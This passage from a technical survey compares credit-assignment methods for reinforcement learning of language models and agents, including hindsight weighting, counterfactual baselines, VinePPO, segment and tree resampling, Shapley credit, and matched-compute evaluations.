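Self-distillation alone improved results on the easier mathematics test but worsened them on the harder one and on tool use. GEAR beat GRPO on all three, but its ablation suggests that the token-level hindsight signal contributed little. On held-out problems from the training domain, GRPO scored 67.6%, weighting each token by its own divergence scored 68.3%, and the full method with segments scored 73.9%. Raising the threshold for starting a segment from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the score to 69.3%. This sensitivity is surprising because the weights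 change each token's credit by at most a tenth, and ruling out chance would require repeated runs.

### Whether an informed opinion identifies what mattered

All these methods assume that a model told the outcome can identify which actions led to it. Zhang objects that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate an action's contribution from luck. The exact hindsight probability summarises how often the policy succeeds after each action. A prompted model instead judges a single episode, and it may favour actions that look sensible given the result.

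RELACE's prompts also change what is estimated, because they replace the original task with an instruction to reach the exact final observation. The score is the probability that a model aiming for that observation would choose the action, not how often the policy had chosen the action when that observation occurred. The observation can also reveal the action. For example, a WebShop product page lists the options the agent has selected, so a click can look necessary only because the page records it.

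RELACE's logs allow a rough test of how far its scores are from real hindsight probabilities. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the average of log(h/π) over the policy's own rollouts equals the information that the actions carry about the return. Information is never negative, so conditioning on the outcome should, on average, make the policy's actions at least as likely as before. In the 1.5B model's WebShop run, the average action score was about 0.92 early in training, while the average hindsight score was 0.24 and had risen to only 0.79 after 200 steps. These averages weight tokens and actions differently from the theorem, but the gap is large. The unfamiliar prompt probably lowers the hindsight scores more than the information about the outcome raises them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that adding hindsight information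 takes the model outside its usual inputs.

GEAR shows a similar problem at the level of tokens. In 100 mathematics responses, the tokens where student and teacher disagreed most were mainly words such as "So", "Let", "But" and "Therefore". Li and colleagues read these as turning points in the reasoning. Some may be, but a model that has the answer is less likely to hesitate or change direction, so it would assign "But" a low probability even where that hesitation led the student to correct a mistake.

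HCAPO and RELACE could not correct for luck even with perfect hindsight scores. In the rare rollout B, c, right, the exact formula gives B a credit of −1.5 because the success was lucky. Both methods clip B's ratio at 0.8 and set any negative adjustment in a successful episode to zero, so B keeps the full positive GRPO credit. In the opposite case, A followed by a wrong answer, the reward is 0 and stays 0 when multiplied by a hindsight weight, so A gets the same blame as the mistake that followed it. Hindsight scores can only give some actions in successful episodes more credit than others, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi accordingly describe their weights as retrospective relevance, not causal contribution.

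## Counterfactual baselines, difference rewards and resampling from a prefix

A trainer can learn what a different action would have led to by running the alternative and comparing the rewards. Telling a model how the original episode ended doesn't provide this information. Researchers first developed this method for teams of agents, where a single reward for the whole team doesn't show how much each member contributed.

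### Difference rewards and COMA

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed difference rewards in 2001. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each agent earns the gap between the team's reward and the reward the team would have received without that agent:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents except i)

Here G is the team's reward, and "without" can mean deleting the agent or replacing its action with a default, such as doing nothing. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so any change in its behaviour that raises its own reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

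Suppose two agents review a software patch, and the team earns 1 if at least one of them finds the bug. If only one finds it, that agent's difference reward is 1 and the other's is 0. If both find it, each gets a difference reward of 0, because the team would still have succeeded if either one had missed it.

Difference rewards require the team's reward in a run that never took place, and somebody has to choose the default. COMA, from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), gets around both problems. A central critic, used only in training, estimates the value Q of any combination of actions, and each agent's own policy supplies the alternatives. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) writes out the resulting advantage, which in simpler notation is

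Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) · Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

where a lists every agent's action, oᵢ is what agent i observes, and the sum runs over all actions a′ open to agent i. The other agents' actions stay fixed. If each reviewer finds the bug half the time, an agent that finds it gets 1 − (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 1) = 0 when its partner has found it too, and 1 − (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0) = +0.5 when its partner has missed it.

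The baseline can depend on the partner's action without adding bias because the two agents choose independently. COMA learned faster and achieved better final results than other multi-agent actor-critic methods at controlling small groups of units in StarCraft. Its developers expected the central critic to be harder to train with many agents.

With a single agent, there are no other agents' actions to hold fixed. COMA's baseline becomes Σ π(a′ | s) · Q(s, a′), which is V(s), and its advantage becomes the ordinary advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The ordinary advantage therefore already makes a counterfactual comparison between the action taken and the actions the policy might have taken instead, so COMA adds nothing to a good critic when one model writes one response.

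### Baselines that depend on the action

Another line of work tried to improve on V(s) with a baseline b(s, a) that depends on the action itself. This breaks the independence condition, so the trainer has to add a correction:

∇J = E[ (R − b(s, a)) · ∇log π(a | s) ] + E[ Σ b(s, a′) · ∇π(a′ | s) ]

The second term sums over every possible action a′ and adds back what the baseline subtracted, so the update is still correct on average. Papers on several methods of this kind reported large gains on simulated robots.

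In 2018, George Tucker and colleagues found that the gains reported for action-dependent baselines had little to do with lower variance. They traced the gains to details of the published code that biased the gradient. They also split the variance of the policy gradient into the parts that come from which states the agent visits, which action it samples and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the part due to the sampled action. On the usual robot benchmarks, that part was small once the trainer had a reasonable V(s), and the learned action-dependent baselines did not measurably reduce the variance below what V(s) achieved.

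The A/B example has the same pattern. Under outcome-only credit, the update for the first token has a variance of 0.04, all of it due to luck in the later answer, and even a perfect action-dependent baseline doesn't reduce it. Nothing follows the answer token, so a perfect baseline would cut its variance from 0.058 to zero, but only if the trainer already knew how likely each possible answer was to be right. Early tokens in a long response are like the first token here. Reducing their noise requires a better estimate of the value after the token, which a trainer can get on text by sampling.

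### VinePPO

Restarting a robot from the middle of a movement requires a simulator that can return to that exact state. In text generation, the state is the prefix, so a trainer can feed any prefix back to the model and sample as many continuations as compute allows. Their average reward is an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value.

Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues built VinePPO on this in 2024. It keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic:

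1. The policy writes a response, and the trainer splits it into reasoning steps with simple rules, such as cutting at line breaks.
2. At the start of each step, the policy writes several fresh continuations from that prefix.
3. The checker scores the continuations, and their average reward becomes the value of the prefix.
4. Each step's credit is the value at its end minus the value at its start. For the last step, the actual reward takes the place of the value at the end.
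5. Every token in a step gets that step's credit, and the trainer discards the continuations.

Suppose we sample nine continuations from the prefix before each step of A, c, right, and 5, 7 and 8 of them succeed. The estimated values are 0.56, 0.78 and 0.89, and the final reward is 1, so the credits are +0.22, +0.11 and +0.11. The formatting token c gets +0.11 only because the estimate after it was slightly too high, and the answer loses the same amount. Such errors move credit between neighbouring steps without changing the total, and they average out over many rollouts, unlike a critic's systematic errors.

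The noise is still considerable. An estimate of a prefix's value V from K samples has variance V(1 − V)/K. With V = 0.5 and nine samples, the standard deviation is 0.17 for one estimate and 0.24 for the difference between two. Reducing that of the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations per prefix. Nine are therefore enough to identify a decisive step, but not one that changes the chance of success by a few percentage points.

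The VinePPO paper justifies its method with a test of PPO's critics. When given alternative next steps from the same prefix, the critic picked the best one barely more often than random choice would. Prediction error alone can hide this weakness, because a critic can predict rewards fairly well by recognising hard problems, without being able to rank two steps in the same solution. Shan and colleagues later found the same weakness in their one-pass critic.

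VinePPO scored higher than PPO and the other baselines on both MATH and GSM8K. It also took up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time, even though it generates far more text. The extra continuations run in parallel and need no training step, so they take much less time per token than the text the model learns from. At any given training accuracy, VinePPO's test accuracy was higher, so it seems to have memorised less. Later experiments also suggest that PPO memorises. When Tran and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, PPO's training accuracy kept rising after its validation accuracy had levelled off.

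The computation needed for resampling grows quickly with response length. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of about eight reasoning steps for a MATH solution. Sampling nine continuations from each of eight equally spaced prefixes adds about 40 times the length of the response. At nine continuations per step, a 10,000-token response with 200 steps would need about nine million tokens of continuations. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their long-response experiments because they considered it impractical there.

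### Fewer and better-placed resampling points

Guo and colleagues reduced the number of prefixes whose value must be estimated. In their method, SPO, a segment can be any stretch of consecutive tokens, whether or not it forms a complete thought. SPO-chain, the version for short responses, marks a token as a cutpoint if the model gave it a probability below 0.9, because, they argue, the value can hardly change where the model was nearly certain. It then places the boundaries so that each segment has the same number of cutpoints, five in the main experiment, and estimates the value at each boundary from nine continuations.

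One of their examples is a word problem about selling trees to buy a cabin. The model multiplied the price of a maple by 600, the number of pines, instead of 24, the number of maples. It had assigned a low probability to the digit 6, so the error fell on a cutpoint.

SPO also gives credit only to the cutpoints and ignores every other token. Guo and colleagues tried this mask with GRPO as well, which helps to separate its effect from that of segment credit. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K:

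| | Credit to every token | Credit only to uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
| SPO-chain | 55.0% | 56.7% |

Resampling added 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. Masking out tokens that the model was almost sure to write therefore gave most of the benefit of finer credit in this experiment, without extra sampling.

The mask changes the expected update because it depends on which token the model sampled. If a token has a probability of 0.95, the trainer ignores it when it is sampled but applies credit when the 5% alternative is sampled. With accurate credit, this matters little, since the likely token's advantage is close to zero. GRPO, however, gives every token in a response the same credit, which doesn't average to zero at a given prefix. The mask then raises the probability of rare tokens after prefixes that were already better than average and lowers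 it after prefixes that were worse.

Segment size mattered less than having segments at all. Placing a boundary after every second cutpoint worked slightly better than after every fifth, and placing one after every hundredth worked much worse. Splitting at cutpoints also worked better than splitting at line breaks or into three equal segments, even though it needed the fewest samples. On MATH with a 7-billion-parameter model, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO with far fewer resampling points.

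### Trees that reuse their samples

VinePPO and SPO-chain discard the continuations they use to estimate values. For long responses, Guo and colleagues instead arranged the samples in a tree and trained on all of them. SPO-tree writes six opening segments for a question, continues each in six ways, and completes each of the resulting 36 prefixes six times. A checker grades the 216 complete responses, and the value of each earlier node is the average of its children's values. A segment's credit is its value minus the average value of the six segments that share its prefix.

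Sharing prefixes reduces the amount of text generated. With opening segments of 600 tokens, as in the long-response experiment, and endings of 800, the tree takes 198,000 tokens, while 216 separate responses of 2,000 tokens would take 432,000. Most of the tree's tokens are in the endings, where the credit is coarsest. Each ending's value is its own 0 or 1, so within the last segment SPO-tree gives outcome-only credit computed from a shared prefix. Training on all 216 responses to one question at once risks overfitting, so Guo and colleagues spread them over eight iterations to limit this.

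They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a context of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens, and tested it on MATH-500 under different token limits. Another team produced DeepScaleR by training the same starting model with GRPO, using more data and contexts of up to 24,000 tokens.

| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 53.8% |
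| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 87.8% |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO falls from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the token limit rises. This suggests that the model learned mainly to reach answers in fewer tokens, which Guo and colleagues also believe. That is useful, and expected if the credit penalises wasted segments. But the experiment gives little evidence that SPO-tree solves problems GRPO can't solve when given enough tokens, and training with long contexts improved accuracy at 32,000 tokens more than SPO-tree did.

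Other tree methods differ mainly in where the branches come from. According to Tran and colleagues, TreeRL branches at tokens where the model is uncertain, TreeRPO samples a tree step by step and compares siblings, and TreePO saves computation by processing shared prefixes once. Tree-OPO takes its trees from a teacher model's search. TEMPO, Tran and colleagues' own method, uses only the ordinary GRPO responses.

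TEMPO therefore needs little extra compute, but it can't choose where responses branch. When all the responses to a question diverge almost immediately, its correction nearly vanishes and it behaves like GRPO. In mathematics, the tokens where responses branched were often words such as "let", "find" and "suppose". These can mark a choice of method, as Tran and colleagues argue, or two phrasings of the same plan. On Qwen3-4B, TEMPO reached GRPO's best validation accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on medical questions. The size of its benefit is uncertain. In a test of group sizes from 3 to 9 with the 1.7B model, it beat GRPO on MATH by only 0.5 to 2 points, compared with 4.6 points in the main comparison.

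### Leaving out a turn, an agent or a segment

When several language models work together, or one works over many turns, the natural unit of credit is a message or a turn. Leave-one-out credit compares the result with what would have happened without that unit, like a difference reward. RLOO also leaves one out, but it omits a whole response from an average. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes two 2026 methods, C3 and CCPO, as leave-one-out analyses of agent turns. Of the 84 papers and systems Zhang collected as relevant to training teams of language models, only C3 explicitly estimated a counterfactual credit for each message as of May 2026.

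Leave-one-out credits may not add up to the team reward when the effect of one participant depends on the others. In the bug-finding example, two successful reviewers both get 0. If the task instead required both of them, each would get 1, for a team reward of 1. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, gives credits that add up to the team reward. It adds the participants one at a time, records how much the reward changes when each one joins, and averages over every possible order.

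| Both agents succeed | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| One success is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both successes are needed | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

SCAR (2025) applies the Shapley value to a single response by treating each segment as a participant. An exact calculation needs the reward for every subset of segments, which is 256 subsets for 8 segments and more than a million for 20, so SCAR estimates the value from a sample of subsets. Zhang suggests using such credits as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

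Credits that add up to the total reward need not give the correct policy gradient, so additivity is a questionable standard for training. In the bug-finding task, if each reviewer succeeds half the time and a single logit controls whether it does, the correct average update to that logit is 0.125. Difference rewards produce exactly this update, while Shapley credits produce 0.19 because they also reward an agent for finding a bug that its partner also found. On text, Shapley credits also require scoring subsets of segments, most of which the policy would never write, such as a conclusion without its derivation.

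SPRO, another method in Zhang's survey, deletes one reasoning step from a finished solution and measures how far the estimated chance of a correct answer falls. Zhang reports that it trained 3.4 times more efficiently than GRPO. But the later steps were written with the deleted step in context, and often restate its result. In the rollout A, c, right, replacing A with B and keeping the rest leaves the answer right, so A would get no credit, although A raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Resampling everything after the change avoids this.

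### The choice of default action

Every counterfactual credit depends on what replaces the action in the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding agent's chance of success is 0.6 after it runs the test suite. The chance would be 0.4 if the agent had done nothing at that turn, and 0.7 if it had taken one of its usual actions, because it usually fixes the bug first. Running the tests therefore gets a credit of +0.2 relative to doing nothing and −0.1 relative to the agent's usual actions. Both credits are correct, so a developer who reads them to find out why an agent failed needs to know which baseline they use.

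The choice of default matters less for training than this suggests. The table compares three defaults for the first token of the A/B example, using true success rates.

| Default | Credit when the model writes A | Credit when the model writes B | Average update to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | −0.6 | 0.15 |
| Always B | +0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| The policy's own mix | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.15 |

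The value of a fixed default token doesn't depend on which token the model wrote, so subtracting it as a baseline doesn't change the average update. The ordinary advantage instead subtracts the average value under the policy's own token probabilities. In this example, that baseline also gives the same update every time, whereas the updates with the fixed defaults alternate between 0.3 and 0.

Two common shortcuts break this equivalence. One is to remove a turn and replay the logged later turns, even though the agent produced them in response to the removed turn. If an agent searched for a file at turn 5 and opened it at turn 6, replaying turn 6 without turn 5 makes the search look useless. The other is to discard or clip negative credit, which makes the result depend on the default, because the default determines which actions get negative credit.

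### When the effect of an action can be known at all

Zhang gives conditions under which a counterfactual comparison can estimate the effect of choosing one action over another. The trainer must restore the same state before each action, and both actions must be possible in that state. Both branches must then use the same continuation policy, time limit, checker and treatment of randomness. Under these conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect.

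Giving both branches the same random numbers changes the variance of the difference between them but not its average. In the A/B example, sharing the random number that determines the answer gives a difference with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.24, while independent draws give the same average with a variance of 0.32.

Without a restored state, the record of what happened may not determine whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a hidden coin flip. To illustrate, suppose an agent can query a north or a south server, and a status light shows which one to use, pointing each way half the time. The agent sees the light in a screenshot and always obeys it, but the log stores only text. Every episode succeeds, so the log shows half the episodes using north, half using south, and a reward of 1 in all of them.

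| Status light | Server used | Reward in the log | Other server's reward, world 1 | Other server's reward, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South | South | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1, the north server always works and the south server works half the time, so choosing north is worth +0.5. In world 2, the servers are swapped, so choosing north is worth −0.5. The two worlds produce identical logs, so collecting more episodes would not tell them apart. We could tell them apart by restoring a few episodes to the moment before the query and trying the other server.

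The problem in the example arises because the action depended on something the log omits. A language model's own training rollouts usually avoid this, because the policy samples each token based only on the prefix, and the trainer has the whole prefix. Given the prefix, the choice can't carry hidden information about the environment, so outcome-only credit is still correct on average even when the environment has hidden state. The risk is greater with logs from people or other agents, transcripts that leave out images or shorten old turns, and any method that infers credit from such records. Zhang requires logged comparisons to meet two conditions: given the recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how each action would have turned out, and both actions must have had some chance of occurring.

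Resampling from text has a related weakness in agent tasks, because feeding a transcript back to the model restores what the model has read but not the environment it was acting on. If the transcript records that the agent deleted a file, and the continuation runs in a fresh copy of the project where the file still exists, the estimated value is for a state that never occurred. Even for pure text, Zhang distinguishes between re-reading a prefix and resuming the original computation with its stored internal state, citing a 2026 result by Matteson that re-reading adds noise to token credit. He proposes repeating supposedly identical branches to measure how much their results differ, so that smaller differences are not mistaken for effects.

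Some environments are easy to restore. A household simulator can save its state, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments with FACTOR, and a coding task can run in a container whose files the trainer copies before each branch. Live systems are harder to restore because web pages change between visits, search engines update their indexes, and other users write to shared databases. An email or a purchase can't be taken back. A service may also limit requests, so that running the first branch changes what the second one encounters. For such tasks, a trainer can build a replica, in which case the credits describe the replica rather than the live system, or estimate the outcome of the alternative branch with a critic or another model. Zhang classes those estimates as predictions until someone checks them against real continuations or interventions.

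## Whether finer credit beats outcome-only credit at equal cost

Sampling continuations, training a critic and restoring an environment all take computation that GRPO avoids. Comparing methods after the same number of policy updates hides this, because an update that needed ten times as much generated text still counts as one update. Under a fixed compute budget, using finer credit therefore means making fewer updates than outcome-only credit would allow. In a survey of papers up to July 2026, Zhang found none that had tested this tradeoff systematically.

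### A matched-compute test

In November 2026, *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* reported such a test for small models, with 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers preregistered each study, fixing its hypotheses and main comparisons in writing before running it. Every method had the same budget of generated tokens, including text that the trainer scored and then discarded, and the researchers also measured the GPU time of every run.

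Their main dense reward resembles VinePPO's. The trainer cuts each response at five fixed positions, samples four continuations from each cut to estimate the value there, and adds each segment's credit to the ordinary GRPO advantage. If the cuts are evenly spaced and responses run to the token limit, the continuations from the five cuts are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 as long as a response. One continuation from each cut adds up to 2.5 responses, so four from each add up to ten responses' worth of text for every response the model trains on. Continuations would then make up 10/11 of all tokens, or about 91%, which matches the measured share.

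For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 updates with plain GRPO but only 50 with the Monte Carlo reward. Training with the reward scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO on held-out MATH problems after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points lower after the same number of tokens. The gap is smaller at equal GPU time, because continuations take less time per token than text the model trains on. Using up the token budget took 0.14 hours with the reward and 0.43 hours with GRPO. When the researchers gave GRPO the same training time as the reward, GRPO still scored 7.8 points higher. At equal tokens, the reward also scored 8 to 10 points lower than GRPO on three Qwen3 models and 9.8 points lower on GSM8K.

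The table shows how estimates that take less compute performed on Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percentage points relative to GRPO. The Monte Carlo rows come from 12 new random seeds and the critic rows from 24.

| Method | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, 4 continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Monte Carlo, 2 continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte Carlo, 1 continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
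| Critic, credit from changes in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, used only as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Using fewer continuations hardly made the updates worse, because randomness in sampling them accounted for only 4% of the average squared size of an update. Much of the remaining noise probably comes from the outcome credit. The trainer adds the segment credit to the GRPO advantage, so chance variation in the final answer still affects every token's credit.

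The researchers also tested a VinePPO-style variant that replaces the GRPO advantage and takes four optimizer steps on each batch. They allowed responses of up to 768 tokens, about twice the earlier limit, and gave every method the training time that GRPO needed to use up its token budget. The VinePPO-style variant and the one-continuation reward each trailed GRPO by 1.1 points, the four-continuation reward by 3.3, and a variant that also trained on its continuations by 5.2. The interval for the one-continuation reward ran from 2.8 points behind GRPO to 0.5 ahead.

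The critics needed no continuations. Each was a linear regression that predicted success from the policy's internal activations, and the trainer refitted it at every update on earlier rollouts. Both critics finished within two points of GRPO. The critic used as a baseline finished slightly ahead at equal tokens, but fitting it added almost a quarter to the training time, so it fell behind at equal training time. At the start of training, the regression explained only about a quarter of the variation in prefix values, so the result is weak evidence about a large, pretrained critic such as VC-PPO's.

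### Gradient tests

Researchers often check a new credit rule without a full training run. They fix a batch of samples, compute the rule's update, and compare it with an independent estimate of the gradient of accuracy. The Monte Carlo reward did well on this test. The part of its update that no reweighting of whole responses could produce had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the corresponding part of the estimated gradient. Shuffling the credit within each response reduced the similarity to about zero.

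In a separate experiment with a higher learning rate, the researchers gave this reward a large weight. Its direction stayed almost perfectly aligned throughout training, at 0.97 or above, but the steps were too large, and the model's accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Its outputs became much more random, and it drifted about 30 times as far from the starting model as it did when the reward had a small weight.

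A second test measures efficiency, which accounts for how noisy an update is. The four-continuation reward was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO per update but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. The test ranked the three Monte Carlo rewards correctly but was less reliable about the size of the effects. Its accuracy predictions assume that a reward with half of GRPO's efficiency per token needs twice the tokens to reach the same accuracy. These predictions were too high for all five rewards in the table, by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. The two critics were predicted to lead by an average of 2.0 and 0.9 points, but led by only 0.2 and 0.0 during training. The test describes one small step from the initial policy, while training takes hundreds of steps with a different optimizer as the policy changes.

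### How far the result reaches

The study covers models of at most 4 billion parameters, responses of at most 380 or 768 tokens, and single-turn mathematics problems with numeric answers. Outcome-only credit is least noisy on such short responses. With the 380-token limit, 73% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's first responses were too long to finish, so every method partly taught the model to be brief. The reward's deficit at equal tokens fell from 14.3 to 6.6 points with the longer limit. That might mean finer credit becomes more worthwhile as responses grow, but the longer limit also let far more responses finish.

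The learning rate may also have favoured GRPO. The researchers used one rate for all methods in the dense-reward comparisons, chosen with a stability test that a rate three times higher failed. A method that makes 50 accurate updates might need larger steps than one that makes 584 rough ones. The researchers also adapted the published methods to their own trainer, for example by using fixed cuts and fewer continuations than VinePPO. The result is strong evidence against spending compute on Monte Carlo credit for small models on short mathematics problems, but much weaker evidence about 10,000-token solutions.

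### A theorem about outcome labels

Learning theory offers a broader argument that intermediate feedback may be unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considered a fixed set of n recorded episodes, each with H steps, in which every step earns its own reward. Under process supervision the learner sees every step's reward, and under outcome supervision it sees only the total. They proved that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, up to factors that grow polynomially with H. The learner fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then trains on the model's rewards with any standard method. Ignoring constants and the confidence level, the resulting error in the estimated return of a policy π is at most

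H^(3/2) · √( C · log N / n )

where N is the number of candidate reward models. C is the coverage coefficient. It compares how often π takes each action in each state with how often the policy that collected the data did so, and takes the largest ratio.

A reward model can match every episode's total and still be wrong about individual steps, for example by being 0.3 too high on one step and 0.3 too low on the next. The proof that totals are enough relies on states that many episodes share. If several histories lead to the same state and the model's accumulated error differs between them, the difference would show up in the totals, because what happens after that state does not depend on the history. A model that fits the totals must therefore have nearly the same accumulated error each time an episode reaches a commonly visited state, so the total error stays small for any policy that keeps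 to such states.

Text has no shared states of this kind. Jia and colleagues note that at the token level, covering every state essentially means covering whole responses, because the last state contains the entire response. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the old one did, the probability ratio for the whole response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The usual guarantees for process labels depend on the same coefficient, so they have the same problem. The theorem still holds for text, but its bound may be too loose to be useful. GRPO partly avoids the problem by sampling new responses from the current policy, but the theorem does not cover that setting.

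*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to learners that collect their own data. It gave an algorithm that learns efficiently from total rewards if some single distribution of data could cover all the policies under consideration. It also constructed a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to d², while one that sees only the total needs exponentially many in d. Without good coverage, learning from outcomes alone can therefore take far more episodes, even when the episodes are very short.

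The polynomial factors can also be large. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that learning from total rewards alone can take on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes to reach an error of ε, even with good coverage, two actions and a deterministic environment. They attribute one factor of H, the number of steps, to the missing step rewards. That factor is 50 for an agent with 50 turns and 10,000 for a response of 10,000 tokens. These figures do not carry over directly to verifiable rewards, because the proof allows a total reward as large as H, whereas a checker's reward is at most 1.

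Their other lower bound covers a case closer to a pass-or-fail checker. If an episode earns 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner working from a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2^H episodes. Similarly, someone opening a lock with 20 two-position dials may have to try about a million combinations if they learn only whether it opens, while feedback on each dial would make the problem trivial. A language model faces the same difficulty on a problem it almost never solves, but a model that already solves the problem one time in ten has successful attempts to learn from.

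For most language model training, though, the theorem makes the wrong comparison. When a checker gives the only reward, every earlier token has a true reward of zero, so the outcome already contains all the reward information. Dense credit adds an estimate of value, which makes the policy gradient less noisy. The theorem counts the labelled episodes a suitable learner needs, not the tokens or GPU-hours a policy gradient uses, so it does not settle whether GRPO should give every token the same credit.

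Jia and colleagues also proved that using the advantage function of any fixed policy as the process reward for each step leaves the best policy unchanged. On average, these advantages sum over an episode to the new policy's return minus the fixed policy's return, and the fixed policy's return is a constant. Using action values as rewards has no such guarantee, and they give an example in which the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least a third of the maximum return.

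### Graded rewards and concentrated credit in agent tasks

The case for finer credit is stronger in long agent tasks, because the noise in outcome-only credit grows with the number of decisions, while the share of tokens needed for five cuts stays the same at any length. Zhang therefore conjectures that the best use of a fixed budget shifts towards finer credit as episodes lengthen. The survey also cites RAGEN, a framework for training agents, in which agents trained with outcome-only credit fell into repeating the same tool calls.

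Controlled evidence is scarcer. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared credit rules that needed no extra rollouts. They trained Qwen3-14B on retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer by looking up and changing records in a shop's database. For each seed, they collected one batch of rollouts and ran one round of training on it with each credit rule. The score is the share of required database changes the agent had made by the end of a held-out task.

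| Reward and credit | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Graded, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Graded, credit only on turns that made visible progress | 0.510 |
| Graded, credit moved to random turns | 0.513 |

The graded reward measures how much of the database ended up correct. With even credit, it beat the pass-or-fail reward by 0.079 (interval 0.009 to 0.149). Zhou and colleagues call this reward dense, but every turn of a rollout gets the same credit, so the method is GRPO with a more informative final score. The gain probably comes from groups in which every attempt fails, since GRPO learns nothing from these groups under a pass-or-fail reward. On average, rewards differed within 65% of groups under the pass-or-fail reward and 90% under the graded ones. A reward with only three levels kept 96% of the gain.

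Concentrating the credit removed the benefit. In 98% of rollouts, all the visible progress came at one turn, the final write to the database. Success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, because the agent had to find the customer, the order and the product before it could change anything. Crediting only the final write leaves those lookups untrained. Moving the credit to random turns did no further harm (over four seeds, compared with five for the other results), so knowing where progress occurred did not measurably help. Accurate advantages would credit a lookup whenever it raised the chance of success, so the experiment is evidence against crediting visible progress, not against finer credit in general.

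These rules differed in how much credit they gave as well as where they placed it, since even credit gives every turn the full advantage. Clipping made the overall updates about equally large, but Zhou and colleagues also ran a stricter test with the same total credit for each rollout. They used a different model, ToolACE-2-8B, on a multi-turn function-calling benchmark with 20 seeds. Compared with splitting the credit evenly over all turns, placing it on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points and placing it on about three turns lowered it by 1.7. Spreading it over every tool call raised success by 1.0 point, which is within the noise. GRPO's usual rule, which gives more total credit, scored 3.3 points above the even split over turns.

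All the comparisons on real models stop after the first round of training, so they do not show what happens once the methods begin collecting different data. In a simulated 12-turn task, Zhou and colleagues found that targeted credit beat evenly spread credit only when the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary steps. They estimate that τ²-bench's checker exposes about 15% of these steps and the function-calling benchmark's about 40%.

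Few other agent studies compare dense credit with GRPO on an equal budget. Ma and colleagues equalised GPU-hours, but they compared two forms of dense credit. The best evidence that finer credit helps with little added compute comes from anchor-state methods such as GiGPO, which need no extra rollouts, although their gains on ALFWorld did not appear with every model. In the video-editing study, a process reward beat outcome-only training only after the researchers phased it out. Zhang also describes CARL, which updates only on the actions where the policy was most uncertain and matched its baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates. That reduces training computation but not necessarily the number of rollouts, which often take up most of the compute for agents.

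### What a fair comparison needs

Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment in full. All but two compared their method with one that gave whole-episode credit, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Just 10 repeated the training to measure how much their results varied, and 21 reported no uncertainty.

A fair budget counts every generated token, including continuations and discarded samples, as well as training time on the same hardware. One critic in the matched-compute study was ahead on tokens but behind on time, so reporting either figure alone would have been misleading. For agents, a fair budget also counts environment interactions, since some methods, such as FACTOR, need several times as many.

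The baseline needs as much tuning as the new method. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* also tested a filter that trains on the prompts the model is predicted to solve about half the time. At equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and both gains held up on fresh seeds. But doubling plain GRPO's learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B matched the filter almost exactly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, doubling the rate lowered accuracy, but a rate that started twice as high and decayed to zero brought GRPO within half a point of the filter. Both methods also need a strict checker. When the checker accepted answers in the wrong format, some runs gradually stopped using the required format, which could have biased a comparison in either direction.

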